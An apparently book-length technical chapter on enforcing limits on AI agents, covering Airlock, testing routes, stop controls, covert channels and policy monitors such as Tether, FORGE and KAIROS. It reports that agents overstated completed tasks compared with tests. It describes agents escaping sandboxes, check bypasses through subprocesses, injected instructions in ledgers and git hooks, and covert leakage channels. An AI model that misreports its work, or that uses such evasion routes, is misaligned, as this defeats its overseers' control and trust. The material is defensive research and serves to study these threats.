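Firmware can also protect a computer from the agent running on it. The kernel rules in the previous section fail if the agent takes over the kernel. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft whose network and file rules still work even then.

The agent runs in one virtual machine and the checks run in another, the Airlock machine. Both are confidential virtual machines, meaning the processor protects their memory from the host computer. The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk of its own. When the agent opens a connection, the Airlock machine checks it against the user's policy and, if allowed, opens the real connection itself. File requests go through a similar check. The Airlock machine also keeps the real credentials out of the agent's reach.

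The platform's firmware doesn't contain these rules. It ensures that the agent's machine shares memory only with the Airlock machine, and that neither the agent nor the host can change this while they run.

Under the threat model, the attacker may control the agent from the start, escape its sandbox and take over its kernel. The host's operating system may also be malicious and cooperate with the agent. Users still have to trust the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, including a full Linux kernel. That is far more code than Anderson's third requirement would allow, though the agent can reach it only through a narrow interface.

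If an attacker breaks into the Airlock machine, its rules no longer protect anything, but most of its past records survive because Airlock copies them to an outside append-only ledger. It doesn't open a new HTTPS connection until the ledger has a record of that connection.

No processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues built the prototype, so they checked its functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a development board that imitates the missing features in software. An agent using GPT-6.1 Sol performed 12 tasks six times in each configuration.

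| Measurement | Change with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Average time per task | 7% longer (85.7 to 91.4 seconds) |
| Local processing within that time | 33% longer |
| Data rate between the agent and the checks | 51–70% lower |
| Small writes that must reach the disk at once | 35% fewer per second |
| Average time per task with the outside ledger | A further 4% longer |

The large slowdowns hardly affect the total time because the agent spends most of it waiting for the model. An agent that mostly moved large files would slow down more. The benchmark measured speed, not whether the agent's answers were correct. The argument for security rests on the design, and no reported trial has tested it with a capable agent trying to get out.

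Airlock doesn't guarantee protection against physical attacks, hardware or firmware flaws, denial of service, or misuse of services that the policy permits. It reduces hidden channels between the agent and the host but doesn't remove them all. Stored files need separate protection against being replaced with old versions.

For the wholesaler, Airlock could stop a compromised agent from opening its own connection to the cold-room controller. It wouldn't stop a request for −18 °C through the permitted temperature tool, and it has no effect on the contractor's app, so the controller would still need to enforce its temperature range.

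### Updates and maintenance access

A limit in firmware is hard for an agent to change, and often for the device's owner too. Sha and colleagues describe a factory whose researchers had found a better process that needed only minor changes to the control logic. The technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped production, so the line manager refused to install the improvement. If the wholesaler wants to keep vegetables at 3 °C in the same room next year, somebody will have to change the range, and will be tempted to make it wide enough for both uses and leave it that way.

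The manufacturer can also change a limit. The drone maker DJI introduced geofencing in 2013 to keep its drones out of restricted airspace. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its no-fly zones in the United States would become warning zones, where the app alerts pilots but lets them decide whether to fly. It had begun making the same change in the UK and several EU countries in January 2024. DJI's reasons were that aviation authorities now publish and enforce their own zones, that remote identification makes offenders easier to find, and that the operator bears final responsibility. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) notes that pilots can switch off remote identification on drones under 250 grams, which makes the second reason weaker for those models.

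DJI's reasoning may be sound for human pilots, but anyone relying on the geofence to limit an agent flying such a drone would have lost that protection by accepting a routine update. The manufacturer is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and the owner should retest the limits after every update.

Signed updates stop an agent from installing its own firmware. The manufacturer signs each new version with a secret key, and the device installs only versions whose signature it can verify. The device should also refuse older versions, because a correctly signed old one may contain a known flaw. Signing doesn't stop a genuine update from relaxing a limit, and it doesn't protect settings that clients can change without an update.

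Refrigeration equipment has had serious flaws in these places. Armis' *Frostbyte10* (2025) reported ten vulnerabilities in Copeland's E2 and E3 controllers. One protocol allowed sensitive operations without checking the caller's identity, according to Refindustry's *Copeland and Armis Address Security Flaws in E2 and E3 Controllers* (2025). CISA's *Copeland XWEB and XWEB Pro* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, warns that attackers could bypass the login on another Copeland product and run their own code. An attacker running their own code there can ignore any limit the same software enforces.

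Cooling Post reports that the security firm Claroty also found flaws in a Danfoss system manager, and thousands of management interfaces open to the public internet. According to Food & Drink Business, the flaws in the Danfoss and Copeland products could let an attacker alter the cooling while the system kept reporting normal temperatures. Both manufacturers have released fixes. These products supervise many pieces of equipment, so a fixed range in each room's own controller could still hold after an attack on the supervisor, provided the supervisor can't rewrite the range.

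The wholesaler should put the controller on a network that only the temperature tool and the contractor's app can reach, and fit a separate thermometer with its own alarm. The contractor can still adjust the temperature from a phone. Changing the allowed temperature range should require a key switch on the controller, which means paying for a visit whenever the room changes use.

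## Testing whether any route or side channel avoids the check

The wholesaler can write a network rule that blocks other machines from reaching the cold-room controller, but a rule with a mistyped address looks much like a correct one. The wholesaler can reliably find the mistake by sending a request that the rule should block. The same method can test for complete mediation on every route in the inventory.

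*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) treats complete mediation as a property of the deployment, separate from the correctness of the check. Tests therefore have to cover both the check and the paths to each resource.

### Thirty tests on fifteen routes

The tester sends two requests on each of the 15 routes, one that the rules permit and one that they forbid, for a total of 30 tests. The permitted request guards against a false pass. If the tester has mistyped a password, the forbidden request fails whether or not the check works, but the permitted request fails too, which shows that something is wrong with the test.

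| Route | Permitted request | Forbidden request |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering tool | 400-euro order for branch 7 | 5,200-euro order for branch 7 |
| Connection opened by a script | Count branch 7's orders | Insert an order for branch 3 |
| Replenishment service | Order for branch 7 | Order for branch 3 |
| Cloud storage API | Read a report | Delete a report |
| Contractor's app | Set −22 °C | Set −10 °C |

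Each request has to use an identity that the agent could use on that route. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) treats every process that runs for the agent as part of the agent, including the model, the code that drives it and anything either of them starts. The tester should therefore run the script from the agent's own shell rather than from an administrator's laptop, which has different keys and network access.

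Some routes should be closed, such as the old migration password and the access key in the retired export script. Both the permitted and the forbidden request should fail on a closed route, so the permitted request no longer shows that the test works. The tester can instead run both requests before closing the route and again afterwards.

A refusal also has to come from the check being tested. The cold-room controller accepts one change every 30 minutes. If the tester sets −22 °C and requests the forbidden −10 °C ten minutes later, the controller refuses because of the timer, and the range limit remains untested. The tester can avoid this by sending the forbidden request first, at least 30 minutes after the last accepted change. Forbidden requests sometimes succeed, so the tester should use a report that nobody needs when testing deletion.

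Indirect routes deserve most of the attention. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,628 attempts to get past the checks in SpecHarness, a program that checks an agent's work against its instructions. None of the 880 attempts that used direct access, malformed requests or invalid tokens succeeded. Of the other 748, which used alternate paths, unusual file paths, subprocesses or fallbacks, 11 succeeded. Subprocesses were the weakest point, with 4 successes in 132 attempts. The researchers excluded the affected paths from their guarantee.

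### Reading the result from the resource

The tester shouldn't rely on the agent's account of what happened. Li and colleagues ran seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, on 87 tasks. The share of tasks the models claimed to have finished was 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points higher than the share that passed the official tests.

The resource's reply can also be misleading. An example in the PostgreSQL manual shows that a row policy can block a change without raising an error. The tester should therefore check the row itself, and check the server's log to see which account made the request.

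The tester needs a different role from the agent's to check whether a write succeeded. If a faulty rule let the agent insert an order for branch 3, the branch policy could still hide that order from the agent's role, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the server had refused it. An auditor's role that can read every branch avoids this. PostgreSQL also has a setting that raises an error whenever a policy would filter a query's results. The manual suggests it for backups, where silently missing rows could be disastrous, and it is just as useful for this test.

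### When the policy service is unavailable

A rule inside the database server can't go down separately from the database, but a gateway that consults a separate policy service can lose that service while the resource behind it still works. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) calls a system fail-closed if it denies actions when its own enforcement breaks, and fail-open if it permits them. The paper adds a third state, "unevaluated", for actions the system reached no verdict on. Counting these as compliant would make the agent look more reliable than it is, and counting them as violations would make it look less reliable.

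The tester should stop the policy service, cut its connection, delay its answers past the time limit and load a damaged policy, sending both requests each time. Even the permitted request should fail. Fatmi specifies that requests should be denied by default after a crash, a timeout or a lost connection. Santos-Grueiro's gate also refuses when the policy version is out of date or a request contains a field that the policy doesn't classify. These last two cases are worth testing because they can arise while every service is running normally.

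After the first refusal, the tester should let all retries finish before examining the resource, because a client might time out, try again by a path without the check and succeed. *ZeroGate* (2026) identifies a fail-open fallback inside ordinary retry logic as defeating the boundary. It allows emergency paths if they need separate authentication, have a defined scope and leave a record.

Refusing everything can be dangerous when the resource is a machine. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot system that fails closed, and acknowledges that this may itself cause failures in time-critical work. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) handles this by refusing ordinary robot actions but authorising a few emergency ones in advance, such as stopping or returning to a marked safe position. If the wholesaler puts a gateway in front of the temperature tool, it could similarly allow colder settings,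 down to −25 °C, while the policy service is down, though the controller keeps cooling in any case.

### What passing shows

If all 30 tests pass, the listed routes handled those requests as intended, but any unlisted route remains untested. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore ties its evidence to a particular version of the inventory and treats that evidence as covering only declared routes.

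Errors in a list of paths can also make a system look safer than it is. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway inside an operating system's kernel, originally claimed that there were 123 paths and that all of them were checked. A rebuilt test found 59 paths, 43 of them with a check. Of the other 16, ten didn't reach anything that needed a check, but six did, and the author withdrew the original claim.

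Testing for a race between two simultaneous orders requires sending two orders at once. A single refusal is good evidence only if a fixed rule produced it. If a classifier makes the decision, the failure rate could still be nearly 10% after 30 correct refusals in a row, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The wholesaler should repeat all the tests after adding any client or permission. A new client adds two tests, and a new permission can change the results on old routes because the ordering tool and a script may use the same database role. The wholesaler should also repeat the tests when a rule changes from raising alerts to blocking, as in the suggested trial of the 6,000-euro limit. *ZeroGate* recommends testing the deployment's layout at that point as well as switching the setting, because alerts alone can't show that the system prevents anything.

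The PostgreSQL manual warns that after permissions change, a row policy that looks them up in another table can briefly apply the old ones to a query already in progress. One remedy it suggests is to wait for all current transactions to finish before relying on the change.

### Actions that continue after a stop

The 30 tests don't cover an operator who tries to stop an agent partway through its work. The frameworks developers use to build harnesses offer three controls for this: a pause for human approval, cancellation and a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The basic tests used small fixed programs without a model, so any failure came from the framework.

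Five of the six can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause held up only the branch that requested approval, so another action in the same step went ahead, and a later rejection couldn't undo it. In 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that could run in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 694 due later did.

The other controls had gaps too. In every framework, an action could still finish after the caller saw that the run was cancelled. Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action when the run resumed after approval. The frameworks also handled time limits differently. OpenAI's SDK doesn't allow one on a tool it can't interrupt, while CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had taken effect.

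Khan then let four models plan the work in LangGraph, with 300 runs each on three tasks. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs:

- GPT-4o: 133
- Llama 3.3 70B: 56
- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 26
- DeepSeek's chat model: 0

The differences came from how often each model requested the consequential action together with another action. Whenever a model did so, the consequential action went ahead.

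These figures overstate the everyday risk, because Khan chose tasks that tended to trigger the problem. The test program also put the approval request and the consequential action on separate branches, and attaching the approval to the action would presumably work better. On an existing customer-service benchmark, none of the 71 batches with a consequential action paired it with a harmless lookup. But nine of GPT-4o's 52 batches contained several consequential actions. On five tasks that needed two such actions, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Newer models may behave differently, and the frameworks would not stop them from making such requests.

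Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate process that every tool must consult before it acts. Each action has a label that stays the same if the framework repeats it. SoundGate applies four rules:

- An action that needs approval waits until somebody decides.
- A rejected action stays rejected.
- Each action can go ahead only once.
- After a run is cancelled, nothing more from that run can go ahead.

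With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 runs had an effect during the pause. In a small trial on the customer-service benchmark, all 20 legitimate changes went through, with a median delay of about a millisecond. When SoundGate was unreachable, the tools did not act.

All of this depends on every tool calling SoundGate before it acts. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, its actions go unchecked. Khan therefore adds kernel rules that let tools open network connections only to SoundGate, so a forgotten tool that needs the network fails with a visible error. Those rules don't cover shared files, local communication between programs or shared memory. A system-call filter can block these too, and Landlock can then allow writing to one folder, but the channels stay open on machines without such protection. SoundGate also can't recall an action it has already released.

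If a cancelled run still places a 400-euro order for branch 7, the wholesaler's database will accept it because the order breaks none of its rules. The tester should cancel a run while an order is in progress, wait long enough for a slow tool to finish, and then check the orders table. An operator who needs a firm stop can also revoke the agent role's permission to place orders, which blocks later orders from any program using that role.

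SoundGate doesn't stop other branches from reading data during a pause. In Khan's words, "A hold fences actions, not knowledge."

### Leaks that change nothing

An unauthorised order leaves a row in a table, but an information leak may leave no trace. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The customer can use wrong answers as evidence, but will generally have no indication if the program passes the data to the program's owner. Lampson calls preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

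An agent that has read supplier prices and then a malicious document is in much the same position as that program. A check on writes may block every forbidden order without stopping the prices from leaking. Even a check on reads may reveal something about the records it hides.

Lampson's strictest solution forbids the program from calling any other program, which he considered impractical. He also required it to keep nothing between calls. Many agents have a memory feature that violates this requirement, so an agent could store a price during one task and reveal it during another. Giving each task separate memory removes that path.

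Lampson distinguished storage channels, legitimate outputs, and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so a system can pass all 30 tests and still leak information through one.

### Errors, timing, storage and permitted outputs

**Error messages** can reveal that a hidden record exists. The PostgreSQL manual warns designers that checks on unique values and on references between tables always bypass row-level security and can leak information as a result. A developers' discussion, *How should row-security affects ON UPDATE RESTRICT / CASCADE ?*, explains why this is hard to avoid. If a user tries to delete a row that a hidden row refers to, the server can refuse, which reveals the hidden row, or it can delete the row and leave a broken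 reference. PostgreSQL keeps the references intact, even though this can reveal hidden rows.

Designers can reduce this leak by having the server generate identifiers. The wholesaler's agent can't choose order numbers or delete anything, so it has few chances to trigger such errors. A gateway can also give the same reply for "forbidden" and "doesn't exist", but a script with a direct connection would still receive the server's own message.

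Some error messages reveal a record's contents as well as its existence. According to PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges*, the server may run part of a user's query on rows that a view is supposed to hide, and an error message may then contain values from those rows. Marking the view as a security barrier prevents this but can make queries much slower, so the option is off by default.

The time a query takes can leak information about rows that row-level security hides, even if no error does, as Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison (2023) showed for both PostgreSQL and Microsoft's SQL Server. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, protected views are secure only in a limited sense, because users can still measure run times or inspect the server's plan for a query. The documentation says that granting any access is probably unwise where such leaks matter.

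Moving the other branches' sensitive data to a separate server removes most of this leak. Restricted procedures and a limit on the number of queries can also reduce it. Lampson suggested limiting a channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative to closing it. If each query reveals at most one yes-or-no answer, the agent needs 17 queries to identify a price below 1,000 euros, which has 100,000 possible values in cents. At 100 queries a day, it could learn at most about six prices a day. Random variation in response times slows such a channel, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can still get a message through.

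**Shared storage** can carry information from one program to another even if they can't both write to it. In one of Lampson's examples, a program that may only read certain files can still send a signal, because another program can detect whether a file is in use. Giving that program its own copy of the files removes the signal. The wholesaler should likewise give each agent its own temporary folder and cache. Designers can easily overlook such storage, as the shared package registry in the OpenAI incident shows.

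**Permitted outputs** are the hardest to restrict because the work requires them. Lampson's example is the bill for running a program, which the program's owner has to receive. A fixed format can reduce the hidden information in a bill to a few bits or tens of bits. An order quantity between 1 and 1,000 can carry about 10 bits, while a page of free text can carry thousands. A gateway can search the wholesaler's reports for branch 3's prices, but it may miss prices the agent has disguised. Fixed report templates help, but keeping the prices away from any agent that writes for outsiders is safer still.

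### What designers usually leave out

Security designs commonly treat leaks through timing, system load and shared hardware as out of scope. Airlock, for example, reduces hidden channels between the agent and its host but doesn't guarantee their removal. Li and colleagues exclude undeclared external channels and any effect outside the environment they can observe.

Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so a promise to close them all would be hard to verify. Closing the known channels can mean slowing every program down to hide timing differences between programs. If the aim is only to prevent unauthorised orders, a timing leak defeats it only if the leak exposes a credential.

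Designers also exclude these channels because many are slow, but a slow channel can still leak a small secret quickly. At one bit per second, a 10-megabyte customer list would take about two and a half years to leak, while a 128-bit key would take just over two minutes. The wholesaler can reasonably accept a slow timing channel near the customer list, but should keep keys on a separate machine that the agent can't reach.

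## What a resource cannot judge and which checks stay with the agent

Branch 7 can receive the wrong goods even when every route has been tested and every known leak closed. Suppose the manager asks for 40 kilograms of sugar and the agent orders 40 kilograms of salt. The database accepts the order because it is for the right branch, costs less than 5,000 euros and keeps the day's total under 6,000. The main objection to resource-side enforcement is that the resource receives an authorised request but has no record of what the user wanted.

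*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) separates whether an action would follow the rules from whether it would do what the user wanted, two questions that people often merge when they call an action "verified". A system can check the first against a budget or a list of permitted files. It can only estimate the second, because it can't observe the user's mind before or after the action. This is a little too pessimistic for ordinary work, since a manager who receives unwanted salt will complain, though only after the delivery.

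Agent-side checks also have to estimate what the manager wanted, but they can read the conversation, which is much better evidence than the order itself.

### Four ways an authorised request can do harm

The objection covers four problems that need different remedies:

- The agent makes a mistake within its permissions, such as ordering salt instead of sugar.
- It takes permitted steps that do harm together. The cold-room controller accepts −18 °C and the database accepts an order for ice cream that needs −22 °C, but neither has any record of the other request.
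- It misuses data after a permitted read. The agent may look up what branch 7 pays for flour, and the database can't stop it from putting that price in a report for a competing supplier.
- It writes harmful text without using a resource at all, for example by telling the manager that fish left overnight on the loading dock is safe to sell.

Either prompt injection or an honest error can cause any of these. *AIRGuard* (2026) points out that an email address can be valid and appear in a document the agent has read, yet still belong to someone who shouldn't receive the message. The test is whether the task justifies sending it.

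Adding rules at the resource can catch a few more mistakes. The database could hold any order for a product that branch 7 has never bought, which might catch the salt. It wouldn't catch a mix-up between two products that the branch buys every week.

### Less authority for each task

One response is to limit what the agent can misuse. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, gives each run of a task its own short-lived credential and removes capabilities once the run has read protected data.

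Somebody first writes a template for each kind of task. When a run starts, the system works out what the template, the person or service behind the run, and the agent's own service all allow, and then applies the resource owner's policy. This sets a limit on what the agent may do, and nobody can raise it during the run. Cloud session policies work similarly. The new part is the Trust Ratchet, which lowers the limit as the agent works and never raises it.

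Silverlock's example is a nightly job that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers:

1. A scheduler starts the job. Before any of the agent's logic runs, the system sets a ten-minute ceiling. The agent may fetch the processor's report, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post one summary in a fixed format to the finance channel. The credential works only with a key that the harness holds, so a copied token is useless on its own.
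2. The agent requests the report. The policy classes it as protected, so the harness holds it back from the model while the system withdraws access to the processor and its support desk. The harness releases the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. If one confirmation is missing, the model never receives the report.
3. The agent reads the ledgers. A memo in one of them contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the harness refuses because the run no longer has that capability. The network also blocks a direct connection to the same destination.
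4. The agent posts its summary. Trusted code has already checked and stored the result, which has room for a status and some totals but no free text. The agent can only pass on a reference to it.

The order of events in step 2 matters most. If the system released the report before closing the support desk, a fast agent could get the report and still use the desk before it closed.

This design works well against data misuse when a task reads data first and then produces a narrow output. It suits the wholesaler's nightly report better than its ordering, because an agent that has read the prices still has to place orders. Work that needs a withdrawn capability has to restart as a new task, and any protected data carried over keeps its classification unless an authorised step lowers it. The design also doesn't detect mistakes, so if the agent adds up the ledgers wrongly, the finance channel receives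 a wrong total in the correct format.

Enforcement happens in the harness and at the network boundary, between the agent and the resource. The harness can check the arguments of a call. The network boundary also covers scripts and other child processes, but encrypted traffic may reveal little more than its destination. Neither covers a leftover credential that somebody uses from another machine, so the ledgers still need their own rules. Both also depend on a shared record of which capabilities remain, and the system must refuse requests if that record is unavailable.

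Silverlock acknowledges that data can still leak through a compromised destination, an overly permissive output format, or a path the checks don't cover. It also assumes that each run acts under one person's authority. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent serving both could answer Bob from Alice's data. Silverlock doesn't claim to solve this, but suggests running the agent separately for each person or limiting its access to what both may see. The paper describes an architecture and reports no measurements of attacks or refused work.

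Google's model in *Beyond Zero* (2026) also authorises individual actions, and can respond to risk signals by investigating, requiring more information or restricting access. According to Silverlock, it uses a reasoning engine to make each decision, so the two designs could work together, and the ceiling would limit how much the engine has to decide.

### Policies that remember earlier actions

The Trust Ratchet changes the rules at a few declared events, while a stateful policy can make each decision depend on everything the agent has done and read.

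*Sapien* (2026) explains why stateful policies are useful through the example of an agent that repays money. The agent learns whom to repay and how much only by reading the transaction history, so nobody can write the name and amount into a fixed rule. A stateful policy can require the agent to list the past week's transactions first, then pay only a sender and an amount from that list. *Sapien* also concedes that there is generally no policy that allows only the appropriate sequences of actions. For example, no exact rule can decide whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

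### How Tether follows data from file to file

*Tether*, written mostly by researchers at Google, gives the most complete account of such a policy. In its main example, an agent may read a company's confidential inventory and upload harmless status reports to GitHub, but must not upload the inventory.

| Step | Label of the report beforehand | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allowed |
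| Copy the inventory into the report | Public | Allowed, and the report becomes Sensitive |
| Upload the report again | Sensitive | Refused |

The first and last commands are identical, and only the report's label differs. Passing the inventory through a temporary file doesn't help the agent either, because each copy keeps the label.

Tether first runs each command in a disposable layer over the real files, while a local proxy holds any network request. It uses the system calls to identify which of 11 kinds of action took place, such as reading, copying or uploading. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

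The labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Let σ(*f*) be the label of file *f*, let *T* be the label of what the agent itself has read, and let ⊔ mean "the stricter of the two". The main rules are then:

- Reading *f* changes *T* to *T* ⊔ σ(*f*).
- Writing to *f* changes σ(*f*) to σ(*f*) ⊔ *T*.
- Copying *f* to *g* gives *g* the label σ(*f*), or a stricter one if the folder requires it.
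- Uploading *f* to an outside host requires *T* ⊔ σ(*f*) to be Public.

The first two rules cover an agent that reads the inventory and rewrites it in its own words. Tether can't observe what happens inside the model, so it treats everything the agent writes afterwards as possibly containing the inventory. Copying a file without reading it leaves *T* unchanged, and the agent can still upload other public files.

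The researchers used Lean to prove seven properties of the policy used in their tests, for action sequences of any length. For example, Secret data never enters the agent's context if the agent starts without any, and the agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. The proofs cover Tether's 11 abstract actions. They assume that Tether identifies those actions correctly from real system calls and that the kernel, the tracing and the proxy are sound. The researchers tested the identification with randomly generated file operations and with an attacking model. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time against the first version and never against the third, after the researchers had fixed the gaps.

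On recorded runs from two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could model. Claude Code's auto mode, running on Claude Sonnet 5, caught 91.6% of them with its default rules and 89.2% when given Tether's policy as text. Tether's perfect score is probably somewhat inflated because the researchers had refined its policy on traces from the same benchmarks, and a company's first policy will probably have gaps.

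The attacks that Tether can't model matter more. Among the remaining runs that the researchers could replay, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required somebody to judge content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file was malicious. The researchers say no formal monitor can handle these. Tether also doesn't yet follow data through database queries or background processes, though it can block these operations or ask the user. This is a serious gap for the wholesaler, whose prices are in a database. FlowGuard, the query rewriter described earlier, tracks data only within a single query.

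### Rules about influence and about used-up permissions

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which records messages, tool calls and results as a graph. An arrow joins two events if the first may have influenced the second. Before each action, FORGE traces the arrows backwards and applies rules written in Datalog, a logic language that always produces an answer from a finite set of facts. One rule blocks an external email if both untrusted text and sensitive data may have influenced it. Unlike a plain log, the graph can separate the work of several agents running at the same time.

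FORGE enforces the policy by construction, provided that every relevant action passes through it and the graph records every relevant influence. It attaches to the agent framework's tool calls and to common web libraries, so code that opens its own network connection bypasses it. For the wholesaler, FORGE would be an agent-side check that also needs a locked-down network to block such connections.

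On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 14.1% of cases when the only defence was repeating the user's request after each tool result. Adding FORGE reduced this to 0.9%, or 0.2% after leaving out attacks whose tool calls FORGE had fully blocked. The attacks in that 0.2% succeeded through the agent's final reply, which FORGE didn't check.

*Agenra* adds permissions that an agent can use up, which makes changing a policy surprisingly risky. Suppose a task may delete file A once and file B once, and the monitor always uses the first permission that fits. The permission for B is listed first, and it is then widened to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission. The remaining permission lets it delete A again but not B, so it can't finish a task it could finish before the change.

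Agenra checks whether a proposed policy change would break existing work before anyone installs it. Its Lean proofs establish that every sequence of calls that worked under the old policy still works under an approved change, provided calls happen one at a time and services return the same results. In a test with 51 changes that the researchers wrote themselves, the check approved all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that broke it. Approval doesn't mean the new policy is safe, because a change can preserve all the old work and still allow new actions, such as a second email when the limit rises from one to two.

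### Holding an action until more evidence arrives

A monitor that must answer immediately sometimes has too little information to judge a request. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows an outside guide to set up a code repository. One step is to install a hook, a script that runs whenever somebody saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so refusing them all would disrupt normal work, but a malicious hook can steal keys.

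The KAIROS system can release, refuse or defer an action. In this case it defers the hook and lets the agent continue on a staged copy of the files. When the agent later saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send out the user's private key. KAIROS refuses that request under the written policy. A second language model then reviews the whole sequence and discards the hook, which never reached the real repository.

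Some actions are easier to hold than others. Staging works for file changes, as described earlier. KAIROS can also hold a request that changes something elsewhere and give the agent a stand-in reply. But when the agent needs the real reply, such as the contents of a web page, KAIROS has to decide immediately whether to allow the request.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases without a defence and in 2.7% with KAIROS. When there was no attack, agents completed 85.1% of tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% without it. When KAIROS refused everything the policy left open, security did not measurably improve, and task completion fell to 42.7%. Deferral and the second model therefore kept many legitimate tasks from failing. Because AgentDojo simulates its tools, the researchers connected KAIROS through an adapter, so the experiment tested its decisions but not the virtual-machine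 boundary.

Holding an action causes problems when later steps depend on it. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, tasks kept 90% of their usefulness when they continued past one held action and 62% when they continued past two or more. The wholesaler could also miss deadlines. If a supplier stops taking orders at five o'clock, holding an order until six amounts to refusing it. The agent may also tell the manager that the order has gone through, because it received a stand-in reply.

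Judging user intent remains a weakness. When an attacker rewrote its injections after each failure, 8.8% of attacks still succeeded. These attacks succeeded on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the second model mistook the attacker's text in that document for the user's wish. KAIROS also recognises sensitive data by matching text, so it could miss a price that the agent has deliberately encoded.

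### Who writes the policies

Somebody has to write down what the agent may do in all of these systems, which is probably the largest practical obstacle. Tether's test policy has 24 rules and long lists of permitted paths and hosts. The researchers wrote it with a language model that repeatedly proposed changes. They compare the difficulty to that of writing policies for SELinux, a mandatory access control system for Linux, where practical policies took about five years to develop. Palumbo and colleagues can use a language model to translate written instructions into Datalog, but somebody has to review the translation because it may omit a condition.

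Even specialists can leave a necessary rule out of a policy. The original policy in *Agenra* was meant to let an agent email Alice the public part of a private report. It checked that the text was public and that the address was Alice's, but not that the text came from the report. Five calls recorded in the agent trials would have sent Alice other text. A new rule blocks those calls, but without another rule, an attacker's text can still pass if the agent runs it through the same cleaning step. *Agenra* does not study how easily ordinary developers can write such policies.

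Proofs can't supply a missing rule, but they make review somewhat easier because seven stated properties are quicker to read than 24 interacting rules.

Silverlock's remedy starts with a log of what the agent does. If a permission goes unused across many successful runs, the system proposes removing it. If a refusal keeps coinciding with failed work, and both the task's definition and the resource's owner support the request, the system proposes allowing it. A person decides whether to accept each proposal, and changes apply only to future runs. The log can support a wrong proposal of either kind. An attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency. The wholesaler's agent might order candles only in December, so a review in October would recommend removing its permission to order them.

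### Refused work, delay and coarse permissions

Tether blocked 74 of the 1,590 honest runs in its tests, or 4.7%. At least 57 of these refusals are defensible, because the agent had edited a protected system file without being asked to (50 runs) or contacted an undeclared host (7 runs). The other 17 came from broad searches that opened secret files along the way, after which Tether treated the agent as having read them. Auto mode, given the same policy as text, blocked only 3.5% of the honest runs but missed 37 attacks.

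Because attacks are rare, even a 4.7% rate of blocking legitimate runs can make most refusals false alarms. If 10 of every 10,000 runs were attacks and Tether blocked them all, it would also block about 470 legitimate runs, so about 98% of its refusals would be false alarms. People who handle those refusals will soon expect them to be harmless, as users do with approval prompts.

FORGE's data rules interfered more with ordinary tasks. When there was no attack, they reduced the task completion rate on AgentDojo from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy, which blocked any consequential action after the agent had read untrusted text, reduced it to 33.2%, and a business would probably soon turn that policy off.

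The checks themselves are fast:

| System | Measured time |
|---|---|
| FORGE | Under 1 millisecond for a typical decision |
| KAIROS | About 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request |
| Agenra | 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds for a typical workflow of three to five calls |

Most of the delay FORGE adds probably comes from a few runs that had to find another way after a blocked action. The average AgentDojo run took 7.70 seconds with FORGE instead of 5.93, but the median rose by only about 6%. KAIROS uses 17.7% more tokens in normal work because its second model has to read the deferred cases. Tether's tracing noticeably slowed the experiments, and its developers recommend replacing the tracing tool.

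Some services can't enforce a rule as precise as the task needs, as with Railway's tokens. The wholesaler can put such a service behind a gateway that holds the real credential and offers only a few narrow operations. The summary tool in Silverlock's example is similarly narrow, since it accepts only a reference to a stored result.

### What checks near the agent do better

A check that reads the conversation can catch some mistakes that no resource could. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on simulated airline customer service, where one rule blocks any luggage booking the customer has not asked for. An airline's database would accept such a booking. Across three models, the share of airline tasks completed correctly rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with FORGE, and in a similar test for a shop it rose from 86.3% to 87.4%. The agents received the reason for each refusal and could correct themselves.

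*Intent Contracts* (2026) proposes a check that would help with the salt order. The agent must state its goal, quote the user's exact words and name the scope of the action. A small trusted model then decides what the user authorised and writes the tool call itself. If the quoted words included "40 kilograms of sugar", that model would be unlikely to order salt. It could still make a mistake, and *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) argues that a model's judgement is too unpredictable to be the only safeguard for safety-critical actions.

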